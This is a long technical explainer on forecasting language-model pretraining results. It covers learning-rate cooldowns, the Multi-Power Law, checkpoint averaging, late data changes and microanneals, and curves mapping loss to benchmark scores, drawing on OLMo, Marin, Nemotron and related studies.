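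In Yano and colleagues' experiment, the constant-rate model with 8 billion parameters had by far the highest loss. Yet on a similar set of multiple-choice benchmarks, it averaged 1.5 points more than the run whose learning rate followed a cosine down to zero. A cooldown barely changes scores on such benchmarks. Written solutions may be more sensitive because one bad token can spoil a long chain of reasoning, but *EvoLM* does not test that explanation.

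The size of the MATH gap is uncertain. With a single answer per problem, all four models solved fewer than 4% of the problems, which is close to the bottom of the scale, and Qi and colleagues trained only one model per condition for this comparison. They attribute the gap to repetition of the data as well as to the missing cooldown. Yano and colleagues also found the opposite effect after fine-tuning, when their constant-rate models beat the best of the others by 0.3 points at 1 billion parameters and 1.1 points at 8 billion, on tests of instruction-following, knowledge and truthfulness. But they searched for the best fine-tuning learning rate for each model, which may have helped the constant-rate models. A checkpoint's raw score can therefore be badly off for some abilities, and the direction of the error may depend on what happens to the model next.

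### Putting the schedule into the formula

One remedy is to fit a curve that takes the learning rate into account. Luo and colleagues start from the observation that two runs tend to reach similar losses if their learning rates add up to the same total, however many steps they took. A run at half the rate has to take about twice as many steps to get as far. They therefore replace the number of steps in the usual power law with the sum of the learning rates so far, and then subtract a term for the effect of lowering the rate:

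L(t) = L₀ + A·(S₁(t) + S_W)^(−α) − LD(t)

LD(t) = B × Σ (η_(k−1) − η_k) × G(η_k^(−γ) × S_k(t)), summed over the steps k from 1 to t

G(x) = 1 − (Cx + 1)^(−β)

S_k(t) is the sum of the learning rates from step k to step t, and S_W is the sum over the warmup. L₀, A, B, C, α, β and γ are fitted constants. A cut of η_(k−1) − η_k in the rate eventually lowers the loss by B times that amount, and G, which rises from 0 towards 1, is the fraction of that reduction reached by step t. The formula is called the Multi-Power Law because it has one power law for ordinary progress and one for each cut.

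B corresponds to the σ²/4 of the one-weight model. Luo and colleagues derived a version of the law for a quadratic loss with many weights, in which B is a quarter of the expected total noise in the gradient. The gradual rise of G also fits the idea that steep directions settle at once and flat ones take thousands of steps. In one experiment, Luo and colleagues trained at a constant rate for 8,000 steps and then cut to 30% of that rate. The gain over a run without the cut grew to about 0.09 nats and levelled off. On their fitted curve, the gain is roughly 0.05 nats 100 steps after the cut, 0.07 after 1,000 and 0.08 after 3,000. A rival formula implies an exponential curve, which levelled off too early.

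To test the law, they fitted it to three runs: a constant and a cosine run of 24,000 steps each, and a 16,000-step run with a single cut. They then predicted the loss curves of schedules that the fit had not included, among them two WSD runs and constant and cosine runs three times as long. The average absolute errors over these curves were small:

| Parameters | Average absolute error |
|---|---|
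| 25 million | 0.0039 |
| 100 million | 0.0038 |
| 400 million | 0.0053 |

Repeating a run with a different random seed changed the loss by about 0.001. The law's error was four or five times this unavoidable noise, but less than a tenth of the 0.071 error of a forecast that left out the cooldown. In a separate test on a cosine run of 128,000 steps, the law had less than a third of the error of an ordinary scaling law fitted to final losses, with about a fifth of the compute.

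The accuracy declined somewhat at higher peak rates and over long runs. Luo and colleagues also fitted the law closely to the published curve of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, but they fitted the whole curve rather than forecasting any of it.

The greater difficulty in forecasting a live run is that the plateau contains no information about B. As long as the rate is constant, every cut is zero and LD(t) is zero, whatever the values of B, C, β and γ. These constants have to come from runs that have already been through a cut. The law has no term for model size, and fitting it to three runs at the size of the large model would save little compute. In the main test, the three fitting runs took 64,000 steps in total, nearly as many as the 72,000 of the longest run predicted from them. Taking B from smaller models uses less compute, but Yano and colleagues' gaps of 0.071 and 0.113 suggest that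 the drop can change considerably with model size.

Qiu and colleagues' correction has only one fitted constant:

loss under the new schedule ≈ loss at a constant rate + α × (change in learning rate) × Tr Σ

The two losses are measured at points where the learning rates add up to the same total, with the peak rate set to 1. A cooldown to a tenth of the peak changes the rate by −0.9, so the loss falls. The theory gives α = 1/4, and in Qiu and colleagues' experiments a single value of 0.21 closely matched the curves across several schedules, model sizes and run lengths. Luo and colleagues had tried a similar formula and found it too crude. Qiu and colleagues think this was because it treated the noise as constant.

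A forecaster on the plateau can't yet apply this formula, however, because it needs Tr Σ, the noise during the run being predicted, which Qiu and colleagues measured on a fixed set of 2 million tokens. They also found that when they subtracted the irreducible loss from each model's loss curve and divided by the final value, the curves from models of different sizes fell on top of one another, which they call scaling collapse. The ratio of the noise to the reducible loss depended on how much of the run was complete but hardly on model size. A forecaster could therefore estimate the missing noise figures for a large model from a small one that has finished the schedule. The evidence so far comes from small networks, including transformers with 10 to 80 million parameters that learned to predict image data and chess moves, and Qiu and colleagues say the results need checking at larger scale.

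### Cooling down a copy

A developer can also measure the drop directly. It copies a checkpoint, trains the copy for a while at a lower learning rate, tests it, and carries on with the original. The test shows how the model would perform if training ended around that point. Repeating this at several checkpoints gives a curve without the plateau's noise, and the forecaster can extend that curve to the end of the run.

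The main drawback of test cooldowns is the compute they use. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model trained on 25 trillion tokens, and estimates that four test cooldowns, two of 1.5 trillion tokens and two of 0.5 trillion, would have used about 16% of the pretraining budget. A variant of WSD called WSD-S keeps the training done during a cooldown by raising the learning rate again from the cooled weights, instead of going back to the plateau weights. In *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, WSD-S reached a lower held-out loss than WSD for the same compute.

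Marin used this schedule for the first 2.7 trillion tokens of its 8-billion-parameter model, partly to track the model's progress. For the first 200,000 steps it ran a cooldown of 1,000 steps in every 10,000. The evaluation losses did not seem to be improving much, so the team switched to 2,000 steps in every 20,000. Cooldowns still took up 10% of training, but both the training loss and several held-out losses dropped noticeably. A reading from a cooled copy therefore depends on the length of the cooldown, and readings are comparable only if their cooldowns are equally long. A short cooldown also still understates what a long final one will achieve.

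On Paloma, the held-out text the team used to track the model, the loss fell on general web text, Wikipedia and scientific papers, but it rose markedly on other collections, including posts from Reddit and 4chan and a set of tweets. The rise came from a formatting difference. Every text in some of Paloma's collections ended with a space, which the team had not removed, and the training documents did not end that way. After the deeper cooldown the model gave those final spaces a lower probability, which raised the average loss for the whole collection. Most of these losses began to fall again after the initial jump. A forecaster who had averaged all the collections together would have seen a smaller benefit from the cooldown and not known why.

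A test cooldown can also reveal a fault that no formula would predict. While the main run continued, Marin took its cooled model and lowered the learning rate by another factor of ten over about 100 billion tokens. The training loss began to rise slowly. Resetting the optimizer did not help, and neither did removing weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. In a second attempt with a slightly higher final rate, the team found that the weights of the model's output layer were growing out of control. A small penalty on the size of the outputs fixed the problem, and the team included the penalty in the model's final cooldown.

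A cooldown reading is hard to interpret if other things change along with the learning rate. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), on a Tamil-first language model, reports that training loss dropped when the learning rate began to fall after 43.5 billion tokens. The developers also changed the data mix and doubled the length of text the model processes at that point, and they say the loss curve can't show how much each change contributed. Nemotron 3 Super's training also switched to higher-quality text at 20 trillion tokens, just as the cooldown began. A test cooldown on the old data would miss the effect of that switch.

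### Averaging the weights

The remedy that takes the least compute is to average the weights of several checkpoints, which needs no extra training. If the weights hover around the valley floor, their average should lie closer to the floor than any single checkpoint. In the one-weight model, averaging N checkpoints with independent errors divides the average of w², and hence the excess loss, by N. Averaging ten checkpoints therefore removes nine tenths of the excess loss, the same as a tenfold cut in the learning rate.

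Averaging checkpoints assumes that they are far enough apart for their errors to be independent, but close enough together that the floor hasn't moved much between them. In *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models*, ByteDance Seed (2025) found that early in a run, after 204 billion tokens, averages of checkpoints 16 or 32 billion tokens apart scored lower than the latest checkpoint alone, probably because they included weights from the unsettled start of training. Later the spacing mattered less. The best spacing was about 8 billion tokens for a model with 1.3 billion active parameters and about 80 billion for one with 10 billion.

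The same researchers tested whether averaging checkpoints can replace a cooldown by splitting a run in two after 1.4 trillion tokens. One copy continued at a constant learning rate and the other went through a cooldown, each for another 250 billion tokens. Averages of the constant-rate checkpoints scored well above both copies early on, and about the same as the cooled copy later. The researchers concluded that averaging could match a cooled model at any point in training.

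NVIDIA's results suggest that averaging checkpoints imitates only short cooldowns well. While Nemotron 3 Super trained, the team averaged checkpoints over windows of 125, 250 and 500 billion tokens, weighting them to imitate a cooldown. On the plateau, the best of the three averages beat the latest checkpoint by 2 to 4 points on the mean of 12 benchmarks, though picking the best of three noisy scores each time probably inflates this gap a little. The gap shrank during the actual 5-trillion-token cooldown, and by the end the two were nearly equal. In trials on a smaller model, averages imitating a cooldown of about 500 billion tokens beat a real one, but averages imitating 1 or 1.5 trillion tokens did not. So an average on the plateau is a fair estimate of what a short cooldown would give at that point, but may understate what a long one will give.

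Marin compared averaged and raw weights through much of its 8-billion-parameter run. At this stage the team used an exponential moving average, which at each step keeps 99.5% of the old average and adds 0.5% of the new weights. On a Paloma collection of English web text, the averaged weights had a loss about 0.015 bits per byte lower than the raw ones, and this gap did not trend up or down during training. In a later phase, at the same learning rate but on different data, it held steady at 0.017.

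If a token covers four bytes on average, 0.015 bits per byte is about 0.04 nats per token, less than the 0.071 and 0.113 that full cooldowns took off the loss in Yano and colleagues' models. The smaller gain isn't surprising, since this average covers only about the last 200 steps, or 2.5 billion tokens, a far shorter window than NVIDIA's. The steady gap is what the ησ²/4 formula implies when the learning rate and noise are constant. The team concluded that tracking the averaged weights adds little information, because subtracting a constant from the raw loss would work as well. A fixed offset doesn't change the shape of the curve, so a forecaster can still use the plateau to see how fast the model is improving, but needs another way to estimate the size of the final drop.

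*Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) similarly treats averages as a steadier view of a run with a constant learning rate, not as a better starting point for later training. Averaging the last four checkpoints of a model learning to handle long texts improved its scores on long-text tests. But the model that started from the average was only 0.15 points ahead after fine-tuning for tasks that involve taking actions.

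Some developers use an average as the model itself. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a run of 20 trillion tokens with a cooldown over the last 5 trillion. At the end of pretraining, the team made many averages with different windows and orderings, and continued training from one that balanced knowledge, mathematics and code. A forecast for such a model has to account for both the cooldown and the choice of average.

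## What happens to a forecast when the training data change during the run?

Developers often change the training text around the time they start lowering the learning rate. *Training Marin 32B* (Google Open Source Blog, 2025) describes a cooldown as a lower learning rate combined with higher-quality data. A forecaster who has worked out the effect of the lower rate still has to predict the effect of the new text, which may hardly have appeared in the run so far.

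### Why developers keep some text for the end

Good training text is scarce. For OLMo 2, researchers at the Allen Institute assembled 10.7 billion tokens of mathematics, most of it written by language models. Spread evenly over the 4 trillion pretraining tokens of the 7-billion-parameter model, it would have been 0.3% of the text. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that they instead used it in a final phase of 50 billion tokens, where it made up 21%. Models tend to forget earlier material as they learn new material, so text should influence the finished model more at the end of a run than at the beginning.

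Late data can also prepare a model for post-training. The developers of OLMo 3 included instructions with answers, and problems with the reasoning written out, in the 100 billion tokens of its midtraining phase. *Olmo 3* compares a trial with this material to one of the same length without it. Before any post-training, the trial with the material scored higher on all six groups of benchmarks and averaged 50.7, against 48.8 without it. Other changes are less deliberate, as when Marin changed the data for its 8-billion-parameter model partly because the original web text was running out.

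### Why the old curve stops working

Changing the training data changes the training loss even if the model learns nothing. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.40 nats per token on web pages and 1.50 on code, which is often more predictable. On a mix of 90% web pages and 10% code, its training loss is 2.31. If the developer switches to 70% web pages and 30% code, the loss immediately drops to 2.13 with the same weights. This 0.18 drop is more than twice the 0.071 difference between the best cooldown and a constant learning rate in Yano and colleagues' smaller model. Switching to text that is harder to predict would raise the loss in the same way.

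Held-out loss avoids this problem because the test text stays the same. But it depends on how closely the new training text resembles the held-out text, including its formatting, and it can miss a change in ability. For example, a few hundred million tokens of worked arithmetic may teach a model to solve word problems but barely change its loss on general web pages, which contain few such problems.

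*Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) states that a fitted law holds only for one family of architectures, one distribution of training text and one training recipe, because the fitted constants depend on all three. A forecaster who keeps the old constants after the training data change is assuming that they also fit the new text.

### The five phases of Marin's 8-billion-parameter model

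Marin documented a run in which the data changed several times. The team decided on the phases as it went, based on the supply of text and the computing time it had left.

| Tokens processed | Main data | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2.7 trillion | 92.6% DCLM Baseline (filtered web pages), 6.1% code, 1.3% mathematical text | High, with short cooldowns |
| 2.7 to 3.78 trillion | The same | High |
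| 3.78 to 4.78 trillion | About 70% better web pages and code, 30% papers, mathematics and reference text | Falls to a tenth of its peak |
| 4.78 to 11.1 trillion | Nemotron-CC (web text from NVIDIA, partly rewritten by language models) and code | High |
| 11.1 to 12.75 trillion | 70% Nemotron-CC, 30% higher-quality sources | Falls to a hundredth of its peak, then stays there |

In Marin's first long cooldown, at 3.78 trillion tokens, the held-out loss on C4, the English web text in Paloma, rose sharply. The lower learning rate should have reduced the loss, so something in the new data outweighed its effect. A forecaster watching only C4 would have concluded that the model was getting worse, though after the cooldown it scored 65.3 on MMLU, ahead of OLMo 2's 63.9 at a similar size and close to the 66.4 of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Marin did not publish a score from just before the cooldown, so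 it isn't clear how much the cooldown added to the MMLU score.

The team suspects that the new web pages differed from C4 in format more than the old ones did, but it did not test this. The next two phases also suggest it. When the team raised the learning rate again and switched to Nemotron-CC, the C4 loss settled considerably lower than it had on the old data at the same rate. In the second long cooldown, which kept Nemotron-CC as the main source, the C4 loss fell a lot. The same model's first long cooldown had raised this held-out loss, so using it to predict the change in the second would have given the wrong sign.

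Between the two cooldowns, Marin ran a short side experiment on the cooled model, holding the learning rate at its low final value and adding the mathematics data from OLMo 2, which it had left out of the cooldown. GSM8K rose from 50.9 to 61.1, while MATH, which has harder problems, rose only from 18.4 to 21.1. The learning rate stayed fixed and there was only a little extra training, so the new data must account for most of the gains. The larger gain on GSM8K makes sense because much of the added data imitated that benchmark, including thousands of its training problems with the numbers changed.

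The finished model scored 61.3 on GSM8K after nearly 8 trillion more tokens, almost the same as the side experiment. Its MMLU score rose from 65.3 to 67.6 over the same period. A short run on the right text seems to have improved performance on arithmetic word problems about as much as the rest of the training did.

At the end of the run, from 12.4 to 12.7 trillion tokens, the team held the learning rate at its lowest value, and the loss curve became much flatter. This suggests that most of the earlier fall in loss came from lowering the rate, which fits the noise explanation of cooldowns.

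### What the learning rate explains and what the data explain

Marin changed the learning rate and the data together in both long cooldowns, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. OLMo 2's developers took a 7-billion-parameter checkpoint after 4 trillion tokens and ran several 50-billion-token cooldowns from it, varying only the data. One of these cooldowns used the original pretraining mix.

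| Model | Multiple-choice benchmarks | Written-answer benchmarks | MMLU | 200 GSM8K problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint before the cooldown | 69.6 | 63.2 | 59.8 | 28.5 |
| Cooled on the original mix | 74.0 | 64.5 | 61.8 | 27.0 |
| Cooled on better web pages, reference text and mathematics | 75.7 | 69.7 | 62.3 | 52.0 |

The lower learning rate accounts for 4.4 of the 6.1 points gained on the multiple-choice benchmarks and 2.0 of the 2.5 points gained on MMLU, but only 1.3 of the 6.5 points gained on the written answers. It did not improve the GSM8K score, which fell by 1.5 points, or three problems out of 200. A forecaster who trains a copy of a checkpoint on the old data with a lower learning rate can therefore get a fair estimate of the finished model's general knowledge, but will miss nearly all of its gain in mathematics.

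The peak rate before the cooldown mattered much less than the cooldown. The developers trained two models for 2 trillion tokens, one at twice the peak rate of the other, then cooled both on 100 billion tokens of better data. The models scored 73.9 and 73.8 on multiple-choice benchmarks. The one with the higher rate scored 2.8 points higher on GSM8K, but the developers want to study that difference further before relying on it.

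The benefits of new text and of a learning-rate cooldown do not simply add up, however. In *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, either in random order or sorted from lowest to highest quality. At a constant learning rate, the sorted order gave a clearly lower held-out loss. Most of that advantage disappeared when the rate decayed, and it shrank more with longer decays and lower final rates. For the sorted data, ending at about a third of the peak rate worked better than decaying to nearly zero. Text that arrives when the rate is a tenth of its peak moves the weights only about a tenth as far, so a forecaster who measured the benefit of new text at a high rate and added it to the benefit of a cooldown would expect too much improvement.

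The size of the late gain also varies with the size of the model. These are the results for the four OLMo 2 models, before and after the final phase:

| Parameters | GSM8K before | GSM8K after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 3.3 | 43.8 | 26.9 | 44.3 |
| 7 billion | 24.1 | 67.5 | 59.8 | 63.7 |
| 13 billion | 37.3 | 75.1 | 63.4 | 67.5 |
| 32 billion | 56.2 | 78.8 | 72.9 | 74.9 |

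For the 7-billion-parameter model, this phase was about 1% of the run. The smallest model finished pretraining barely above chance on MMLU, and a forecast based on that checkpoint would have predicted a similar score for the finished model. The late gains on GSM8K were 40.5, 43.4, 37.8 and 22.6 points, from the smallest model to the largest, so a forecaster cannot assume that a large model will gain as much as a small one. Part of the gain for the three larger models came from averaging the weights of several finished runs. Putting every model in a scaling ladder through the planned final phase would show how the gain shrinks with size.

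### Short trial cooldowns

A developer can test a source of text by training a copy of a nearly finished model on it while lowering the learning rate to zero. OLMo 2's developers call this a microanneal. They mixed a small set of mathematics data with roughly the same amount of general web text, trained on the mixture, and then ran the benchmarks. Their 19 microanneals used 130 billion tokens in total, fewer than three full annealing runs would have used.

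In one test, about 200 million tokens of mathematics raised the score on the 200 GSM8K problems from 28.5 to 63.5, while MMLU barely moved, from 59.8 to 60.1. In another, the developers used synthetic word problems with solutions written as code, and the GSM8K score fell to 25.0. When a language model rewrote the same kind of material as ordinary explanations, the score rose to 65.5. A source's subject matter alone is therefore not enough to predict its effect.

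These trials can detect large effects much better than small ones. With 200 problems, a score near 64 has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the trials could distinguish 25 from 65 but could not rank 61, 63.5 and 66.

The control matters as well. Olmo 3's developers usually trained on 5 billion tokens of the candidate text plus 5 billion of web text, and compared the result with training on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. Both runs go through the same cooldown, so the difference between them comes from the candidate data. For their mathematics sources, the developers reported gains over the checkpoint before the cooldown, and those gains include the effect of the lower learning rate.

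The length of a trial also affects its result. The score on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, rose by 5.0 points with 5 billion tokens of rewritten Python code and by 13.5 points with 12.5 billion. To approximate the real run more closely, the developers combined the promising sources into full trials of 100 billion tokens. They had to run these on earlier checkpoints because pretraining was still under way, and they warn against reading the scores as forecasts of the final model. The average score rose from 49.7 in the first round of trials to 53.1 in the fifth, although only the fifth excluded text that overlapped with the benchmarks.

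They also ran two deliberately lopsided cooldowns of 100 billion tokens, which show how much the choice of data can change:

| Data in the cooldown | Science multiple choice | Other multiple choice | Written answers | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web, questions and answers, instructions | 66.3 | 78.1 | 72.5 | 27.5 | 11.9 |
| Web, mathematics, code, written-out reasoning | 62.5 | 69.6 | 65.9 | 60.8 | 35.6 |
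| Final mix | 66.4 | 77.4 | 73.1 | 57.3 | 31.2 |

The mathematics scores span 33 points, the code scores 24, and the science multiple-choice scores 4. So until the developer has chosen the late training data, a forecast of general knowledge can be fairly narrow, but a forecast of mathematics or coding has to be very wide.

The Marin team ran its own microanneals before its first long cooldown, mixing about 70% original data with 30% from a candidate source. Adding more "high-quality" text, such as scientific papers and Wikipedia, consistently lowered the loss on held-out text of the same kind but made benchmark scores worse. The team thinks this happened because papers and encyclopaedia articles displace the quizzes and other question-and-answer text that are more common on general web pages, and that such text helps a model learn from the solved examples that many benchmarks place before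 each question.

No mixture beat the original data until the team added FLAN, a Google collection of instructions and questions with answers. The best result came from 70% original data, 15% FLAN and 15% high-quality text, while 30% FLAN with no high-quality text did worse than the original data. But the team distrusted FLAN's repetitive templates and left it out of the first long cooldown. When it tried FLAN in the later side experiment at a low learning rate, the MMLU score went from 65.3 to 65.1. A benefit seen in one short trial may therefore disappear under a different schedule.

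In *#934 Phoenix Cooldown Mix Ablation*, the Marin team says its earlier cooldown tests did not carefully control for changes to the data mix partway through a run. The team set out to compare four mixes under the same cooldown, starting with the original data and adding new sources, and to judge them by Paloma loss, loss on instruction data and MMLU accuracy. The earlier trials had shown loss and accuracy moving in opposite directions, so it makes sense to measure all three.

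Formatting alone can reduce a trial's score to zero. Olmo 3's developers tested instruction data with and without the special markers that separate the turns of a conversation. With the markers, the GSM8K score fell from 49.43 to 0 because the model began writing them in its answers and the scoring program could no longer find the result. With the same template in ordinary text, the score was 46.02.

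### Repeated text

High-quality sources are small, so developers who want more data from them have to repeat them. OLMo 2's developers made final mixes of 50, 100 and 300 billion tokens, and used their mathematics data four times in the largest. In a microanneal, the score on a GSM8K sample was 63.5 with one copy of the mathematics data, 66.0 with two and 65.0 with four, differences too small to distinguish from noise.

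Repetition breaks a forecast that counts every token as new. Bryant and Liu propose a law that separates the two kinds of token:

loss = E + (L₀ − E) × h / (1 + h)

h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c·N^γ/D^δ

N is the number of parameters, T is the number of tokens processed, including repeats, and D is the number of distinct tokens. E is the irreducible loss, and L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing. Fresh text increases both T and D, so the last two terms shrink, but repeated text increases only T, so the last term stays the same and no amount of repetition can bring the loss down to E. Because N is in the numerator of the last term, a larger model needs more distinct text to keep that term small. A law that treats T and D as the same quantity will forecast too low a loss for a run that has started to repeat its data.

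Bryant and Liu fitted their law without the largest runs or largest datasets, then tested it on those. It had the lowest error in 16 of 18 cases. The evidence on repetition in language models is more limited. Only one of the five published language-model datasets they used includes repeated text, and a rival law had lower error in one of the tests on small transformers trained on simple stories.

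The limit on useful repetition varies. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) cites earlier work by Muennighoff and colleagues, who found that developers can repeat web text about four times before the returns fall significantly. Olmo 3's developers allowed their best web pages to appear up to seven times. Far beyond that, higher quality no longer makes up for the repetition. In Marin's *High Quality Many Epochs vs. Lower quality fewer epoch*, the team trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 42 billion tokens each from the question site Stack Exchange. One model saw a filtered set of 1.26 billion tokens about 33 times, and another saw a larger, less filtered set about twice. The second model did better on every measure.

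Repeating text also makes the training loss less informative, since the model may remember what it has already seen. When Marin fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B on a fixed set of examples, the loss dropped abruptly at the start of each new pass. A forecaster who read those drops as general progress would expect too much from the finished model.

### Test questions in the late data

Data added late in training often resemble benchmarks, and some contain the benchmark questions. Marin accidentally included GSM8K test problems in the first cooldown of its 32-billion-parameter model. With the standard prompt, the model then scored about 22 points below the weakest comparison model on GSM8K. That prompt marks each calculation with special tags, but the leaked copies used a different format, and the model had learned to assign those tags very low probability.

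Marin repeated the cooldown from the same checkpoint with the same learning-rate schedule, but used cleaner mathematics data and the better shuffle, and added some Python code partway through. GSM8K rose from 54.7 to 69.1 and HumanEval from 29.3 to 42.7, while MMLU rose only from 72.9 to 74.7. The learning rate doesn't explain these gains, since its schedule was the same in both runs. The other changes overlapped, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each contributed.

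Olmo 3's developers compared a cooldown on data containing leaked benchmark text with a cooldown on data without it. Removing the leaks lowered the scores on some benchmarks, including the reading test DROP, but raised the score on GSM8K. Some of the lost points may have come from useful practice rather than memorised answers, because the developers also removed the benchmarks' training examples.

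If test questions leak into the training data, a model can reach a loss that a forecast from a scaling law would have ruled out. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, trained models of up to 344 million parameters on web text mixed with different numbers of copies of the MATH test set. A single copy was enough for models to reach a loss below the irreducible loss of the scaling law for clean data.

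## How is a loss figure turned into a predicted benchmark score?

After estimating the final loss, allowing for the cooldown and any late change of data, a forecaster usually converts it into a predicted benchmark score using a loss-to-accuracy mapping, a curve fitted to models whose loss and benchmark score are already known.

Forecasters fit a curve, commonly a logistic or an exponential, to a graph of benchmark score against loss on which each point is one model. These models may come from a scaling ladder, or they may be checkpoints from earlier runs or other developers' finished models.

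### The logistic curve

On a multiple-choice test, a model that knows nothing scores at chance, and no model can get more than all of the answers right. Accuracy therefore tends to trace an S as the loss falls, and the logistic curve has that shape:

A(L) = c + (a − c)·σ(k(L₀ − L)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

A(L) is the predicted accuracy at loss L. The chance level c is 0.25 with four options and close to 0 when the model must write out its answer. The ceiling a is the accuracy the curve approaches at very low loss. It can be below 1 because several popular benchmarks contain ambiguous or wrongly labelled questions, as Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) note in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. The function σ rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when its input is 0, so L₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between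 chance and the ceiling. The constant k sets how sharply the curve rises around that point.

A forecaster knows c in advance but has to estimate a, k and L₀ from the data. If every model in the fit has a loss well above L₀, they all score near chance, and their scores give almost no information about where the rise will start or stop.

### The exponential law

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, used a formula without a ceiling. It gives the error rate, which is 1 minus the accuracy:

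Err(L) = ε − k·exp(−γL)

Here ε is the error rate of a model with a very high loss, not the irreducible loss it stood for in the earlier scaling law. The constants k and γ are also fitted, and this k is unrelated to the one in the logistic formula. Since e^L is the perplexity, the formula is a power law in perplexity, with the error rate equal to ε − k × perplexity^(−γ).

A simple case shows where such a formula could come from. Suppose a benchmark requires the model to reproduce an answer of ℓ tokens exactly, and the model gives each correct token a probability of exp(−L). It gets the whole answer right with probability exp(−ℓL), so the error rate is 1 − exp(−ℓL), which is the exponential law with ε = 1, k = 1 and γ = ℓ. With ten tokens, cutting the per-token loss on the answer from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the success rate from 14% to 37%. For real benchmarks, Gadre and colleagues estimated all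 three constants from data.

When L is well above L₀, σ(x) is nearly e^x, so the logistic curve is close to the exponential law with ε = 1 − c and γ equal to the logistic k. The two curves diverge as scores improve. The table compares a logistic curve with c = 0.25, a = 0.95, k = 5 and L₀ = 2.2 to an exponential curve with the same chance level that matches it at losses of 2.6 and 2.4.

| Loss | Logistic accuracy | Exponential accuracy |
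|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 28.3% | 28.7% |
| 2.6 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 2.4 | 43.8% | 43.8% |
| 2.2 | 60.0% | 67.5% |
| 2.0 | 76.2% | 120.8% |

A forecaster whose best model had a loss of 2.4 could not use these data points to choose between the curves. At a loss of 2.2 the forecasts already differ by 7.5 points, and at 2.0 the exponential curve predicts an impossible score. The exponential law is therefore safest for models that still score well below the maximum, such as the small ones Gadre and colleagues trained.

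### Gadre's test of the two-step method

That experiment, first released as a preprint in 2024, covered 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, trained on the public text collections C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb. The number of training tokens per parameter, M, ranged from 5 to 640. Developers often over-train small models, which means using far more text than the best split of compute between model size and training data would call for, because small models take less compute to run. A forecasting method therefore has to work for over-trained models too.

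For the first step, Gadre and colleagues started from the usual law with one term for parameters, N, and one for tokens, D, and gave both terms the same exponent, 2η. Compute is C = 6ND and M is D/N, so N = √(C/6M) and D = √(CM/6). Substituting these gives

L(C, M) = E + (a·M^η + b·M^(−η))·C^(−η)

where E is the irreducible loss and a and b are fitted constants. Changing M moves the curve up or down, but it leaves the rate at which compute reduces the loss unchanged. Gadre and colleagues' curves for different values of M did run nearly parallel.

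They fitted this law to five small models, which took 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP altogether to train. It predicted the held-out loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on 900 billion tokens, to within 0.7%. Training that model took about 300 times as much compute as the five small ones combined.

The factor of 300 applies only to the loss. To predict benchmark scores, the researchers added a sixth model to the fit, with 1.4 billion parameters and 20 training tokens per parameter. This raised the compute for the fit to 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about a twentieth of what the largest target needed. Their forecast of the average error rate over 17 benchmarks was off by a relative 0.05% for that target and 3.6% for the over-trained model with 900 billion tokens.

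The sixth model accounted for nearly nine tenths of the compute in the fit, and when the researchers left it out of the mapping, the error rose from 0.05% to 10.64%. Five small models were enough to find the loss curve, but the mapping needed a model that scored considerably higher on the benchmarks.

Forecasts for single benchmarks were much worse than forecasts for the average. This is how far off they were for the model with 6.9 billion parameters, as a percentage of the actual error rate:

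| Training text | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29.0% | 15.0% | 16.8% | 79.6% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 5.2% | 14.4% | 8.4% | 25.7% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26.1% | 16.6% | 1.9% | 82.0% | 2.94% |

If a model got 30% of the questions wrong, a forecast with a relative error of 80% would have been 6% or 54%. Deviations on single benchmarks probably go in different directions and mostly cancel in an average. The average therefore helps a developer who wants to know whether a new recipe is better overall, but not one who is worried about a particular dangerous skill.

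The 17 benchmarks were also selected from 46. Gadre and colleagues kept those on which at least one of their 154-million-parameter models had scored 10 points above chance. They left harder tests such as MMLU, on which their models scored close to chance, for future work.

### A ladder for single benchmarks

In 2024, Akshita Bhagia and colleagues published a ladder that forecasts scores one benchmark at a time. According to Krajewski and colleagues, the method works on tests where the model assigns a probability to each listed answer and the most probable one counts as its choice. The first step predicts the loss on the correct answers, rather than the average loss over general text, and the second step converts that loss into accuracy. The developers of Llama 3 used the same design, with a logistic curve for the second step.

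The ladder models had from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and their training data ranged from the compute-optimal amount to ten times as much. The targets were a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion trained on 5 trillion. By the standard rule, training the two targets took about 5.6 × 10²³ FLOP in total, and training the ladder took 1% of that. On four of the eight benchmarks, the forecast was within 2 points of the actual accuracy. On the other four, the average error was 6.9 points.

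Bhagia and colleagues found that the harder benchmarks often had noisier readings. Noise makes the curve fitted to the small models less precise, and it also shifts the score that the forecast has to match. Training fewer ladder models to save compute tended to make the forecasts worse.

### How many benchmarks follow a smooth curve

Gadre and colleagues released their results for all 46 benchmarks, and Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to them. This paper came out a year before the study of small runs that Lourie also led. It asks how often a single benchmark gives a forecaster a usable curve at all. The researchers sorted the benchmarks by what happened to the scores as the loss fell:

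| Group | Scores as the loss falls |
|---|---|
| Predictable | Rise, without too much variation around the trend |
| Inverse | Fall |
| Non-monotonic | Switch between rising and falling |
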